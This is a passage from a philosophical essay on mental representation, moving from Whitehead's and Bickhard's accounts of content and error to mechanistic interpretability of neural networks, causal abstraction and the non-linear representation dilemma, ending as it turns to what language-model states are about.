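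A backswing isn't true or false. Although the comparison is attractive, a process account still has to explain how a phase of an activity can be mistaken.

### Whitehead on inheriting the past

The British philosopher Alfred North Whitehead gave the most ambitious version of this view in *Process and Reality* (1929). He held that the world ultimately consists of momentary events of experience, most of them unconscious, rather than lasting things. Each event *prehends*, or takes up, earlier events and makes something new out of them. Prehension is causal, because the earlier events help determine what the later one is like. It is also a primitive kind of perception, because the later event feels the earlier ones. So for Whitehead, a single relation makes the earlier events both causes of the later one and objects of its experience.

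This works quite well for memory. Lovejoy argued that yesterday's fire is absent from today's thought, so something else must stand in for it. Whitehead could reply that the fire is still there as something the thought inherits.

Error is much harder to explain. Nora's experience can inherit only from what has happened. If the glass holds gin, the gin is among the causes of her experience, and there is no water in the glass to be one. If the objects of her experience are just what it inherits, she is not wrong about anything. The simplest causal theory of content had the same problem.

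Whitehead's lectures *Symbolism* (1927) offer a possible solution, using Aesop's fable of the dog that drops its meat to snatch at the reflection in the water. The dog's experience does inherit from the water and the light, but the dog mistakes what it sees for a sign of a second piece of meat. Although this describes the mistake well, there is no second piece of meat for the dog to inherit from. So when the dog is wrong, being directed at something can't be the same relation as inheriting from it.

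### Systems that keep themselves going

Accounts that explain representation in terms of anticipation leave more room for misrepresentation, since what a creature expects may not happen. Mark Bickhard, a philosopher at Lehigh University, has developed the most detailed account of this kind, which he calls *interactivism*. On his view, to represent something is to anticipate that an interaction with one's surroundings will go a certain way.

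In *The Interactivist Model*, Bickhard blames the difficulty of explaining representation on an ancient Greek picture of the world. Parmenides argued that nothing can change, because for A to become B, A would have to disappear into nothing and B come out of nothing. Later thinkers replied that the world is made of unchanging substances or atoms, which only mix and rearrange. Bickhard thinks this picture leaves no room for truth and error to arise from a world without them. Other sciences have abandoned the picture. Chemists once explained fire by a substance, phlogiston, and now explain it as a process, combustion. He thinks the study of the mind has yet to make the same change.

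Bickhard uses this idea against Kim's exclusion argument. He reads Kim as assuming that only basic particles have causal powers and that their organisation is just the setting in which they act. Bickhard replies that, according to quantum field theory, there are no particles, only fields. Fields are processes, and a process cannot exist without some organisation. So if organisation has no causal power, nothing does. This is a good reason not to dismiss organisation, but Kim's premise that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause applies equally to fields. And even if the organisation of Nora's brain has effects, it doesn't follow that the relation between that organisation and water has any.

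Bickhard's own account begins with two ways in which a process can last. An atom stays as it is unless something hits it hard enough, and it would last just as well in isolation. A candle flame is *far from thermodynamic equilibrium*, meaning it lasts only while energy and materials flow through it. It soon goes out in a sealed jar. But the flame also helps keep itself going. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, keeps the temperature high enough for burning, and draws in fresh air. Bickhard calls such a process *self-maintenant*.

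A process serves a *function* for a system, in his sense, if it helps keep that system going. A parasite's heartbeat serves a function for the parasite but harms its host. An organ *has* a function if the rest of the organism depends on it to do something. Our other organs can keep working only if something filters the blood, so a diseased kidney still has the function of filtering it.

Bickhard's functions depend on how the organism works now, not on history as Millikan's do. He argues that only a system's present state can affect what it does next, so a function that consists in a history has no effects. His account implies that Swampman's heart would have a function straight away, and that Swampman could represent a glass of water in his first second of life.

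It is less clear that helping a system to last is enough for a standard of right and wrong, since a flame that goes out has not made a mistake. Bickhard, in *Interactive Knowing*, says that a system need not have an interest in its own existence, and that its existence matters because it makes a difference to how the world goes on. But a rock's existence also makes a difference, so a better defence is that a self-maintaining system sets a relative standard, since only some of what it does helps it to continue.

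Hume's followers would object that no "ought" follows from an "is". In *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, Bickhard answers that their argument assumes we can always replace a new term with the terms that define it. Some terms get their meaning from a set of constraints, as "line" does from the axioms of geometry, and we cannot replace those terms this way. He accepts that this removes an obstacle without showing how to derive a norm from facts.

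### From the bacterium to the frog

A flame can only burn, but some systems can change what they do to suit their surroundings. Bickhard's standard example is a bacterium in water where the sugar concentration varies from place to place.

1. While the bacterium is heading towards more sugar, it keeps swimming.
2. If it is heading towards less sugar, it tumbles for a moment and then swims again.
3. Swimming on helps the bacterium only if its surroundings meet certain conditions, such as there being more food ahead.
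4. So in swimming on, the bacterium *presupposes* that these conditions hold. The presupposition is true if they do and false if they don't.

Suppose an experimenter adds a substance that affects the bacterium's receptors as sugar does but has no food value. The bacterium swims towards it and gets no food. Its receptors are working normally, but what it presupposes is false. Bickhard regards such a presupposition as a minimal form of representation.

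A frog may have two flies within reach and a worm to one side, while the shadow of a hawk gives it reason to jump into the pond. It can't do everything at once, so it needs some internal way of keeping track of its options before it selects one. Bickhard calls the states that do this *indications*. An indication can be wrong even if the frog never acts on it. For example, it may indicate that flicking the tongue to the left would lead to eating when there is nothing edible there.

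Bickhard (1993), in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, uses a simpler system to show which part of this process has content. A detecting process in the system ends in one of two internal states, A or B, and each state makes a different strategy available. State A by itself indicates only that the surroundings are of whatever kind produces A. But the system links A to a strategy, and so in effect predicts that the strategy will end as expected in surroundings of that kind. Bickhard calls the detection *contact* with the world and attributes *content* only to the prediction.

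Bickhard gives a third answer to the question of what the frog's visual state represents. Millikan said food, and Neander said something small, dark and moving. For Bickhard, the visual response only distinguishes one situation from another. It sets up an anticipation that flicking the tongue in a certain direction will lead to eating, and the content belongs to this anticipation. If the frog snaps at a piece of card, the anticipation is false.

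Indications can also form chains. Nora can get a drink from the refrigerator, but first she has to open the door. In complex animals, Bickhard thinks, these chains branch into large webs, and familiar objects correspond to stable parts of a web. His main example comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. A child looking at the front of a toy block could turn it round to see the back, and then turn it round again. Each possible view or movement leads to the others. They all remain available if the child puts the block in a box and leaves the room, but not if someone burns it. On this account, to represent the block is to have this cluster of linked anticipations.

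### The argument against encodings

Bickhard thinks that almost all other theories of content make the same mistake, which he calls *encodingism*. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S. This is useful because a telegraph can send dots but not letters. However, the dots stand for S only for people who already know the letters, so the code borrows its content from another representation. He argues that not all representations can work this way:

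1. An encoding gets its content from the representation it stands in for.
2. That representation may be another encoding, but the series must end somewhere.
3. Suppose it ends with a basic encoding, X, which does not stand in for any other representation.
4. Then X could borrow its content only from itself. But to say that X represents whatever X represents does not give it any content.
5. So some representations are not encodings.

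The conclusion seems right if we accept this definition of an encoding, but it is unclear whether other theories of content treat representations as encodings. Dretske would say that the brain pattern in his learner means *cow* because of its past relation to cows, not because it stands in for another representation of a cow.

Bickhard replies that natural relations do not help. A neutrino detector's count may vary with nuclear fusion in the sun, but the count is informative about fusion only to physicists who know of the connection. A brain state that varies with a table is also causally related to the trees that supplied the wood. Bickhard argues that nothing in the state makes it represent the table rather than the trees, so theorists who say that it represents the table are relying on their own knowledge of the state and the table.

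This is a good argument against the view that content is only correlation. It is much less effective against Dretske and Shea, who also appeal to how a system uses the correlation. Bickhard himself says that the frog survives as long as its detections are suitably connected with flies, and that the frog need not represent this connection. If the connection can make the frog's anticipations useful without the frog knowing about it, perhaps it can also help fix the content of the frog's states.

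### Errors that a system can detect

Bickhard also requires a theory of representation to explain how an animal itself, and not just an observer, can detect that it has misrepresented something. Animals learn from their mistakes, so at least some of them must be able to do this. He thinks other theories cannot explain how.

According to an old sceptical argument, we cannot check our own representations, because we would have to step outside ourselves and compare them with the world. Bickhard thinks the argument works against theories that explain content by correlation or history. A frog cannot consult the history of its species to find out what its states mean. Even if it could, it would then have to compare this meaning with what is in front of it, which would require another representation. On his account, the system compares how it is prepared for an interaction to go with how the interaction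 actually goes, and both are inside the system. For example, Nora drinks from the glass expecting the taste of water, but tastes gin.

Bickhard can therefore explain how error could have effects. He admits in the 1993 paper that in the simplest systems very little follows from the failure of an anticipation. But if a system tries new responses after a failure and keeps its existing ones after a success, whether its anticipations are true affects what it does later. This is an advantage over accounts on which content only describes what a mechanism does. Still, it explains only how truth and falsity affect what happens *after* Nora drinks, since she would have reached for the glass in the same way whether it held water or gin.

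The demand is also less of a problem for other theories than Bickhard suggests. Dretske's learner gets no milk from a horse, and this affects what the learner does in future, whether or not the learner knows what the brain pattern has the function of indicating. Bickhard could object that the learner detects only that an action failed, not that a representation was false. But the same seems true on his own account. Nora can compare the taste she expected with the one she gets, but she can't check everything she presupposed against the world. If a refrigerator door doesn't open when she pulls it, something she presupposed was false, but the failure alone doesn't show whether the door is locked or stuck.

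Bickhard allows that error detection is fallible and that only sufficiently complex creatures can do it. Fallible error detection seems enough for learning but not for answering the sceptic, who can go on doubting that there is a glass in front of them even if every sip tastes as they expected.

### Whether anticipation already has content

To anticipate something usually means to think that it will happen. If Bickhard used the word in this sense, he would be explaining content in terms of content. Dewey's example of the smell and the rose raised a similar difficulty.

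In *Interactivism*, Bickhard acknowledges that "anticipation" is a normative notion that needs explaining, and he explains it in terms of function. An anticipation is a state that prepares the system for its own processes to go one way rather than another, and its function is to help the system select what to do. We can describe such a state without mentioning content, so the account need not be circular.

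But if Nora's anticipation is just preparation for certain processes in her own nervous system, it is not obvious why it should be about a glass. Bickhard answers that the interaction will work only if the surroundings are suitable, and that the anticipation's content consists of the conditions the interaction requires. He thinks an anticipation could not be what it is without presupposing these conditions, just as an arc of a circle could not be the arc it is without being related to the circle's centre.

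The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because an arc has just one centre, while many different surroundings could make an interaction go as expected. Nora's duplicate on Twin Earth is prepared for the same sequence of tastes and swallows, and XYZ would produce it as well as water does. So both seem to anticipate the same thing, roughly that something drinkable is within reach. The 1993 paper observes that detection does much of what Fodor wanted narrow content to do, because it connects the same internal state with different liquids on different planets. But Bickhard denies that detection has content.

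This has an advantage over Fodor's version of narrow content. The anticipation that there is something drinkable within reach is true or false without our specifying which planet the thinker is on. The disadvantage is that Nora's belief is no longer specifically about *water*.

It also becomes harder to explain how people share beliefs. Nora, at the table, anticipates reaching for the glass, while her brother in the doorway would have to walk over to it first, so their actions depend on different conditions. Bickhard could reply that their webs overlap, since both anticipate what would happen if they got to the glass and drank. That would explain some agreement, but he would need to say which part of each web counts as the shared belief.

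### Success, truth and distant subjects

An interaction can fail even when the belief that guides it is true. Suppose the glass does hold water, as Nora believes, but someone bumps her arm as she lifts it. Bickhard can say that she also presupposed that nobody would bump her, and that this was false. But he accepts that there is no limit to what an interaction presupposes. The failure then shows only that at least one of these presuppositions was false, and we still need a way to separate her belief about the water from the rest.

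Now suppose the glass holds another harmless liquid that tastes just like water, and Nora drinks it without noticing anything odd. Bickhard handles this case better than Moore, who held that a conclusion is true if it restores a broken habit. For Bickhard, indications are true or false even if nobody acts on them. Nora may have learned that water behaves in a certain way in chemical tests, and this liquid would not behave that way. So Bickhard can say that her belief is false because some of the interactions it indicates would turn out differently.

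The 1993 paper also distinguishes a false prediction from an *instrumental* error, in which a strategy ends as the system predicted but fails to achieve the system's goal. The distinction is sensible, but it does not fit easily with what Bickhard says elsewhere about the bacterium. When the bacterium swims towards the useless substance, the swimming may go as usual. If truth requires only that an interaction goes as expected, the bacterium has made no false prediction. If truth requires that swimming helps to keep it alive, the bacterium is wrong but cannot detect its mistake.

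Distance in space poses little problem for this theory. Someone abroad can represent their living room because they could get back to it by taxi, plane and train. The past is harder to account for. If somebody burned the toy block yesterday, the child may remember it but can no longer turn it round. The child might expect to find ashes, but the memory is about the block. The Jurassic fern is as hard a case for Bickhard as it was for Dewey.

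Numbers seem even further from action. Bickhard imagines a system that tries each strategy three times before giving up, so that its activity is an instance of three. A second system inside the same thinker could interact with the first, much as the first interacts with the world, and so come to represent this feature of the first system's activity. A third system could do the same with the second, and so on. This is plausible for small numbers, but Nora can also understand that there is no largest prime number, and that thought is not a prediction about how many times anything in her will happen. She may build it out of simpler thoughts, but then the theory needs an account of how she combines them.

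### What Bickhard concludes about machines

Bickhard does not think that representation requires a living body. In 1993 he wrote that the organisation it requires is no more mysterious in a machine than in a nervous system. But he also concluded that passive systems cannot have genuine representations, because content consists in indications of possible interactions. He therefore held that research on building artificial thinkers must be a branch of robotics, not of programming theory. On his view, the symbols in an ordinary computer have content for its users and designers, but not for the computer. He also denies content to connectionist networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units. Training makes their patterns of activation respond to certain inputs, which he calls contact, but it does not give those patterns content.

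Bickhard's argument against passive systems does not show that only robots could have representations. In *Inter- and En- activism*, Bickhard (2016) quotes his original model, in which two abstract machines each take the other's outputs as inputs. One machine is the system and the other is its environment, and neither needs a robot's body. A chess program that predicts its opponent's replies, makes a move and then receives the new position would seem to interact with its environment in this sense.

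If functions depend on self-maintenance, being a robot is not enough to have them. Most robots keep running because people charge and repair them. Shea's machine on a track comes closer to maintaining itself, because it returns to its charging point. But we can imagine a robot that predicts the results of its movements, detects its errors and learns from them, although nothing it does helps to keep it running. It would meet Bickhard's demand for detectable error without having the kind of functions that he thinks make error possible.

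## When an internal state of a neural network has a causal role

Bickhard denied that training gives a network's internal patterns any content, but his argument did not depend on what any particular pattern does. Researchers can now find out in detail what a pattern does. Neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of Nora's neurons at once and can precisely alter even fewer, but anyone with a copy of an artificial network can read all of its internal states and set any of them to a chosen value. If the dual-role problem persisted only because we cannot see every cause inside a head, it should disappear in artificial networks.

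In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine cognitive scientists with this kind of access to brains. Many people have argued that these scientists would still be far from understanding thought. A complete record of neural activity does not show which computation the activity carries out or which parts of it represent anything.

### Units, directions and features

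A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the activations of units in the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds the results, and usually applies a simple function to the total. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. An *intervention* sets an activation to a chosen value during a run and lets the later layers compute from that value.

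*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain trained networks by finding the mechanisms inside them. Researchers usually describe those mechanisms in terms of "features". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use this word in two senses. A feature is sometimes something in the network, such as a unit, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve, positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. The first is a vehicle and the second a content, and only the vehicle passes anything on to the next layer.

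The two senses correspond to different questions about a language model. We can ask about its contents, such as whether it represents facts about the world or only facts about which words occur together, and about its vehicles, such as whether it represents those facts with single units or with patterns across many units.

Early work on image classifiers suggested that single units might encode properties such as *red* or *vertical edge*. But many units respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now often look for *directions* instead. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives an example in which two units encode two binary variables, X₁ and X₂, along axes tilted by 20 degrees. When X₁ and X₂ are both 1, the activations are about 1.28 and 0.60. When X₁ is 0 and X₂ is 1, they are about 0.34 and 0.94. Changing X₁ therefore changes both units, and neither unit is the vehicle of X₁. But if we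 plot the two activations as a point on a graph and turn the axes by 20 degrees, the first coordinate equals X₁, so the vehicle of X₁ is a direction on the graph.

According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, networks generally encode information in directions or in subspaces spanned by several directions. If so, a rotation or other linear map is enough to find that information. *Causal Abstraction* suggests that the hypothesis may be too restrictive, and that we should treat any way of dividing up a network as a claim to test.

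### Harding's three criteria

Once researchers have found a candidate vehicle, they need a way to decide whether it represents anything. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on theories of content like Shea's to propose three criteria. A pattern of activation represents a property of the input, in the context of a task, if:

1. the pattern carries information about the property (*information*);
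2. the system uses this information to perform the task (*use*);
3. the pattern could misrepresent the property (*misrepresentation*).

Researchers usually test the first criterion with a *probe*. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, a probe is a separate classifier that they train to predict something from a network's activations. For example, a probe might learn to predict from a language model's activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry information about grammatical number.

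A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to intervene, for example by changing the activations to indicate a plural subject and checking whether the model then writes "are" where it would have written "is". *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) describes a related test for beliefs, in which the model's behaviour should get worse as the supposed belief becomes less accurate.

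Interventions can also give misleading results. One common method removes from the activations the information that lets a linear probe predict a property, then checks whether the model performs worse. Williams and colleagues report Harding's argument that this method cannot distinguish the content being tested from other content that occurs with it. If plural subjects in the test sentences also tend to be longer words, removing information about grammatical number may also remove information about length, and the model may have been using length.

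The third criterion is more controversial. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. This seems right about explanation, since a system can represent everything correctly and still fail because of a fault elsewhere. But the criterion also helps settle what a state represents. We could not tell from information and use alone, for example, that someone wearing the prism glasses misrepresents where things are.

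The same work objects to making representation relative to a task, because we can then say less about what a pattern represents in general. This is a real drawback, but it may be unavoidable if a network uses the same pattern differently in different tasks.

### Translating a network into an algorithm

Harding's second criterion requires the system to *use* information, and causal abstraction makes this idea more precise. It compares a whole network with a whole algorithm, which is a hypothesis about the steps the network takes to reach its answers. Each variable in the algorithm should correspond to something inside the network.

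To state the comparison, we treat both as *causal models*, meaning sets of variables with a rule for how each one depends on others. Call the network *L*, for low level, and the algorithm *H*, for high level. An alignment map, τ, translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. A second map, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm describes the network correctly if, for every intervention *i* that ω can translate,

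τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*)).

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the algorithm, and run the algorithm. If the two sides always agree, someone who knew only the algorithm could predict what the network does when we leave it alone and what it would do if we changed its internal states.

### A circuit that compares two pairs

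Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. It involves two pairs of things, such as two shapes and two faces. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but other primates and pigeons have not succeeded. Some researchers concluded that the task requires a mind that manipulates symbols, and doubted that neural networks could learn it in a way that would generalise.

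An obvious algorithm compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then compares the two results. Write A₁ and A₂ for the shapes, with 1 for a diamond and 0 for a square, and A₃ and A₄ for the faces, with 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. The circuit has three further variables:

- B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and otherwise 0;
- B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and otherwise 0;
- C is 1 if B₁ = B₂, and otherwise 0.

A small network can implement this circuit. It has inputs x₁ to x₄, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output, y. Most of its units apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The units compute:

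- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃);
- k₁ = ReLU((h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)), k₂ = ReLU((h₃ + h₄) − (h₁ + h₂)), k₃ = h₁ + h₂ and k₄ = h₃ + h₄;
- y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄).

To translate, we read B₁ as 1 when h₁ = h₂, B₂ as 1 when h₃ = h₄, and C as 1 when y = 0. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second hidden layer, so we leave it out of the translation.

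Suppose the input is a diamond, a square, a smile and a frown, encoded as (1, 0, 1, 0). Both pairs differ, so the answer should be "yes". We then run the network again on the same input but set h₃ and h₄ to 0, the values they would have if the faces matched. This corresponds to setting B₂ to 1 in the circuit.

| | Ordinary run | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs x₁ to x₄ | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
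| First hidden layer, h₁ to h₄ | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, **0, 0** |
| Second hidden layer, k₁ to k₄ | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Output y | 0 | 0.01 |
| Network translated: B₁, B₂, C | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Circuit run directly: B₁, B₂, C | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

The last two rows agree in both columns, as the equation requires. The last two weights have to be negative, because if they were +0.99, the ordinary run would end with y = 1.98 and the network would wrongly output "no". *Causal Abstraction* has a larger version of this network, in which the corresponding terms are also negative.

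An intervention like this one, which copies in values from a run on another input, is an *interchange intervention*. For networks trained rather than built by hand, researchers measure how often the network and the algorithm give the same output after such interventions. This proportion is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

A trained network is unlikely to have separate units for B₁ and B₂. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a method that searches for a rotation of a layer's activations that aligns the network with the algorithm. On a version of the pairs task, the alignment reached 99 per cent accuracy. The researchers could not find a match when they treated sets of units as the variables without a rotation. So a network with no built-in symbols had learned something very like the algorithm that psychologists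 proposed.

### What the middle of the circuit represents

B₂ seems to meet all of Harding's criteria. Its value carries information about whether the faces match, and the circuit uses this information to reach the answer. It can also misrepresent. After the intervention, B₂ has the value for matching faces although one face is smiling and the other frowning, so the circuit gives the wrong answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the units h₃ and h₄ together inherit this content, because they play B₂'s role in the network.

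The units h₃ and h₄ seem to have both roles, given our assumption that the inputs stand for faces. They affect the output, which we can check by changing them, and they represent something about the faces. If x₃ and x₄ instead stood for arrows pointing up or down, the same two units would represent that the arrows point the same way, and every number in the table would be the same. As with Fodor's symbols, the causes fix how the states are related to each other but not what they are about. Geiger, Harding and Icard deliberately set aside the question of how inputs and outputs get their contents.

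They also describe a second circuit, which makes even the causal part less clear. This circuit compares the shapes and separately works out the final answer from all four inputs, perhaps by looking it up in a table. No single part of it compares the faces, but we can infer whether they match from the other two results. For example, if the shapes match and the answer is "yes", the faces match too. So a suitable map can translate this circuit into the first one. Interventions also translate, though less simply. To set B₂ to 1, we have to rewire the part that produces the answer so that it copies the result of the shape comparison.

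The equation holds for the second circuit, so it gives no reason to say that the circuit does not really compare the faces, though many people would say this.

### When any algorithm will fit

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that cases like this are everywhere if we put no limit on the alignment map. Their theorem has five conditions:

1. it is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with strings of text;
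2. different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
3. for each possible output, every layer has some pattern of activation that would produce it;
4. the network is large enough, and its layers come in a suitable order, to have room for the algorithm's variables;
5. the network solves the task.

Under these conditions, *every* algorithm for the task satisfies the equation for some alignment map, at least for interventions that use values the system could reach from actual inputs. Sutter and colleagues argue that the conditions are mild. For example, they show that, if we ignore rounding, the second condition almost certainly holds for transformers (the usual type of language model) whose weights are still random.

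The fifth condition limits the theorem to algorithms that give the same answers as the network, so "any network implements any algorithm" is too broad a summary. A network that solves the pairs task, for example, does not also implement a procedure for adding numbers. The theorem is still damaging, because the point of causal abstraction was to find out *which* of the many possible routes to an answer a network takes.

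The theorem holds roughly because a layer's activations determine what the input was (the second condition), so a complicated enough map can recover the input and assign whatever values the algorithm would have at that stage. The third condition ensures that some pattern of activation will produce whatever output the algorithm requires after an intervention, and the reverse translation only has to return that pattern. The match between network and algorithm is then due mostly to the map, which depends on detailed knowledge of both. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, meaning that the map fits particular cases without capturing a general rule.

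### The experiments

The theorem does not show that anyone could find such a map in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. On the pairs task, they compared a map that left the units as they were, linear maps, and more flexible non-linear maps. With linear maps, the accuracy for the circuit above fell substantially by the third layer of the trained network, as earlier work had found. With non-linear maps, the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the fall with linear maps does not by itself show where the network makes its comparisons. The most flexible map also achieved over 80 per cent accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

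A rival algorithm, which first stores the identity of the first object, stayed at about 50 per cent with all three kinds of map. After further tests, Sutter and colleagues concluded that the map they had trained was probably not powerful enough, since the information it needed seemed to be there. The result therefore may not show that flexible maps can rule out an algorithm.

They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to finish a sentence about two people. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the sentence mentions the giver first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other person's name.

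With non-linear maps, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100 per cent for models of every size with random weights. These models could not do the task, so they did not even meet the theorem's fifth condition. An algorithm can fit a network that never gives the right answers because the test counts only runs with an intervention. Translating a state and then straight back changes nothing, so the network still fails. But when part of the translated state comes from another sentence, the map has to produce a new state, and it can learn to produce one that the random network happens to turn into the right name.

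How flexible the map had to be depended on how long the model had been trained. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map fitted it almost perfectly throughout training, while simpler non-linear maps fitted perfectly only later. Linear maps came close only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance. Perfect accuracy was therefore not enough to show that the model had learned the algorithm, though it might be evidence of this if the map was simple.

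### Putnam and Searle

Philosophers had already raised a similar problem. In 1988 Putnam, by then a critic of comparisons between minds and computers, argued that implementing a computation would be far too easy if it only required some mapping from physical states to computational ones. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. Suppose a rock warms from 10 degrees to 11 and then 12, and a program goes through states P, Q and P. If we map 10 and 12 degrees to P and 11 to Q, the rock has run the program by this standard.

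The natural reply is that the rock would not have matched the program in other circumstances. Given a different input, the program might have gone from P to R, and nothing in the rock corresponds to that. In "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996), David Chalmers also required the states to have parts. Each part of the computation must correspond to a part of the physical system, and the causal relations among the parts must match.

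Causal abstraction includes requirements of this kind, so Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the new theorem as an even stronger triviality argument. The translation of the rock only redescribes what happened that morning, while the theorem's maps also give the right results for interventions, and their variables behave like separate parts we can change one at a time. But Newman's objection to purely structural claims still applies if we can choose the causal variables freely.

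However, the theorem applies to systems that already solve a task, which a rock does not. It matters because it shows that even when a system behaves intelligently, the causal facts alone may not single out one account of how it does so.

### Restricting the map to linear ones

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. The theorem then no longer applies, and the experiments suggest that linear maps distinguish trained models from untrained ones fairly well. Another reason to prefer linear maps is that a later layer can more easily use information it can extract with a weighted sum, which is what its units compute. Neuroscientists often make the same assumption when they look for information in brain recordings.

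This response assumes that networks encode the relevant variables linearly, and the evidence for this is mixed. In small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, researchers found what they call "onion" representations, in which a vector's direction indicates the symbol and its order of magnitude indicates the symbol's position. Two occurrences of the same symbol therefore lie along one line, and no rotation will put them on separate axes. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear vehicle in a pretrained large language model. These claims are compatible, because a model could encode information non-linearly without using it, or non-linear encoding could occur only in smaller networks.

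Searching only with linear maps risks circularity, because researchers will then find only linear vehicles, and their success will not show that there are no others. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this. They find it natural to take their results as support for the linear hypothesis, since linear maps follow the model's performance so closely, but say they cannot justify this intuition formally. They also found cases in which a linear map was more accurate than the model itself, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. They advise using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise examining the trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity.

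### Requiring the map to generalise

A map that only fits the cases used to find it should fail on new ones. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, and its accuracy was low. By contrast, Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work in which researchers used linear maps to find variables that helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

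They develop this into a second response to the theorem. On their view, the second circuit *does* implement the first, because the translation lets us control it in all the ways the algorithm describes. That is probably enough if we only want to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs for one system at one time. But we usually also want to know what a system will do with untried inputs or after further training. Suppose a child succeeds with shapes and faces, and we say that she compares each pair and then compares the results. We then expect her to succeed with shapes and arrows. If she cannot, we were wrong about what she had learned, or at least about how general it was.

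The small network implements the circuit exactly on inputs of 0 and 1, but this does not show that it can tell whether any two pairs of numbers stand in the same relation. It gets (0, 1, 0, 3) right, although the second difference is three times the first. But for (0, 1, 0, 300) it computes 299 − 0.99 × 301, which is 1.01, and wrongly answers "no". The units in the first hidden layer do not misrepresent the inputs, since they still indicate correctly that both pairs differ. The error comes from how the later units combine the comparisons, and no intervention with inputs of 0 and 1 would have revealed it.

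Requiring generalisation assumes that we can say which new inputs belong to the same task. This is easy for names and currencies, but often the task is vague. It also assumes that good explanations must predict new cases. Someone who thinks that explaining just means finding what we could change to get a different result has no reason to require this. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that what counts as a good explanation depends partly on the interests of the people who want one.

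Their view therefore resembles Egan's in part. Williams and colleagues take a similar attitude to vehicles. They discuss a popular method for finding features that gives a longer or shorter list depending on the researcher's settings, and they doubt that one list has to be the true one. They recommend judging each list by how well it supports understanding, prediction and control. But our interests do not decide everything. Once we have chosen to ask about new names, the map's failure on them is a fact about the map and the model.

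### Error and the choice of algorithm

The choice between algorithms also affects whether a network can misrepresent anything. Suppose a trained network behaves like the circuit, except that one pair of different faces puts it into the state it normally enters when the faces match. If we describe the network by the circuit, we can say that it misrepresents these faces as matching and therefore answers wrongly. But the network implements the circuit only approximately, and it perfectly implements a second algorithm, which differs from the circuit only in classing this pair with the matching ones. Under that description, its state means something like *matching, or this particular pair*, and it has made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem again. Intervening on the network does not solve it, because the second algorithm predicts the result of every intervention at least as well.

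Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two reasons to prefer the first algorithm. The larger system might treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it, or the first algorithm might be simpler and so predict better in general. The appeal to correction resembles what Dretske and Bickhard say about learning from failure, and it would give the network a standard that does not depend on us. But it applies only if something in or around the network corrects the network's errors. The training procedure does this by changing the weights when an answer is wrong. Many deployed networks no longer change their weights this way, so any such standard would have to come from their history.

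There is some reason to think that networks that learn to generalise come to rely on compact procedures, so a simple description of a network may predict well what it will do next. But a simpler algorithm can be useful to us without being the standard for whether the network is right or wrong.

We could also start with an independent theory of what the network's states represent, and count an algorithm as implemented only if its variables match those contents. This would exclude most of the contrived maps. But causal role alone could not then give the states in the middle of a network their content, because we would need to know their content before we could identify their causal role.

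## What the states of a language model could be about

Geiger, Harding and Icard could assume that the inputs to their small circuit stood for shapes and faces. We can't make that assumption about a language model, because its inputs are text. Software splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers called a vector. The network transforms these vectors layer by layer and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

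Suppose researchers find a vector in the middle layers that is active on text about cats. It could be about at least four things:

- the word "cat";
- the word's statistical company, meaning the other words that tend to occur near it;
- what people believe about cats;
- cats.

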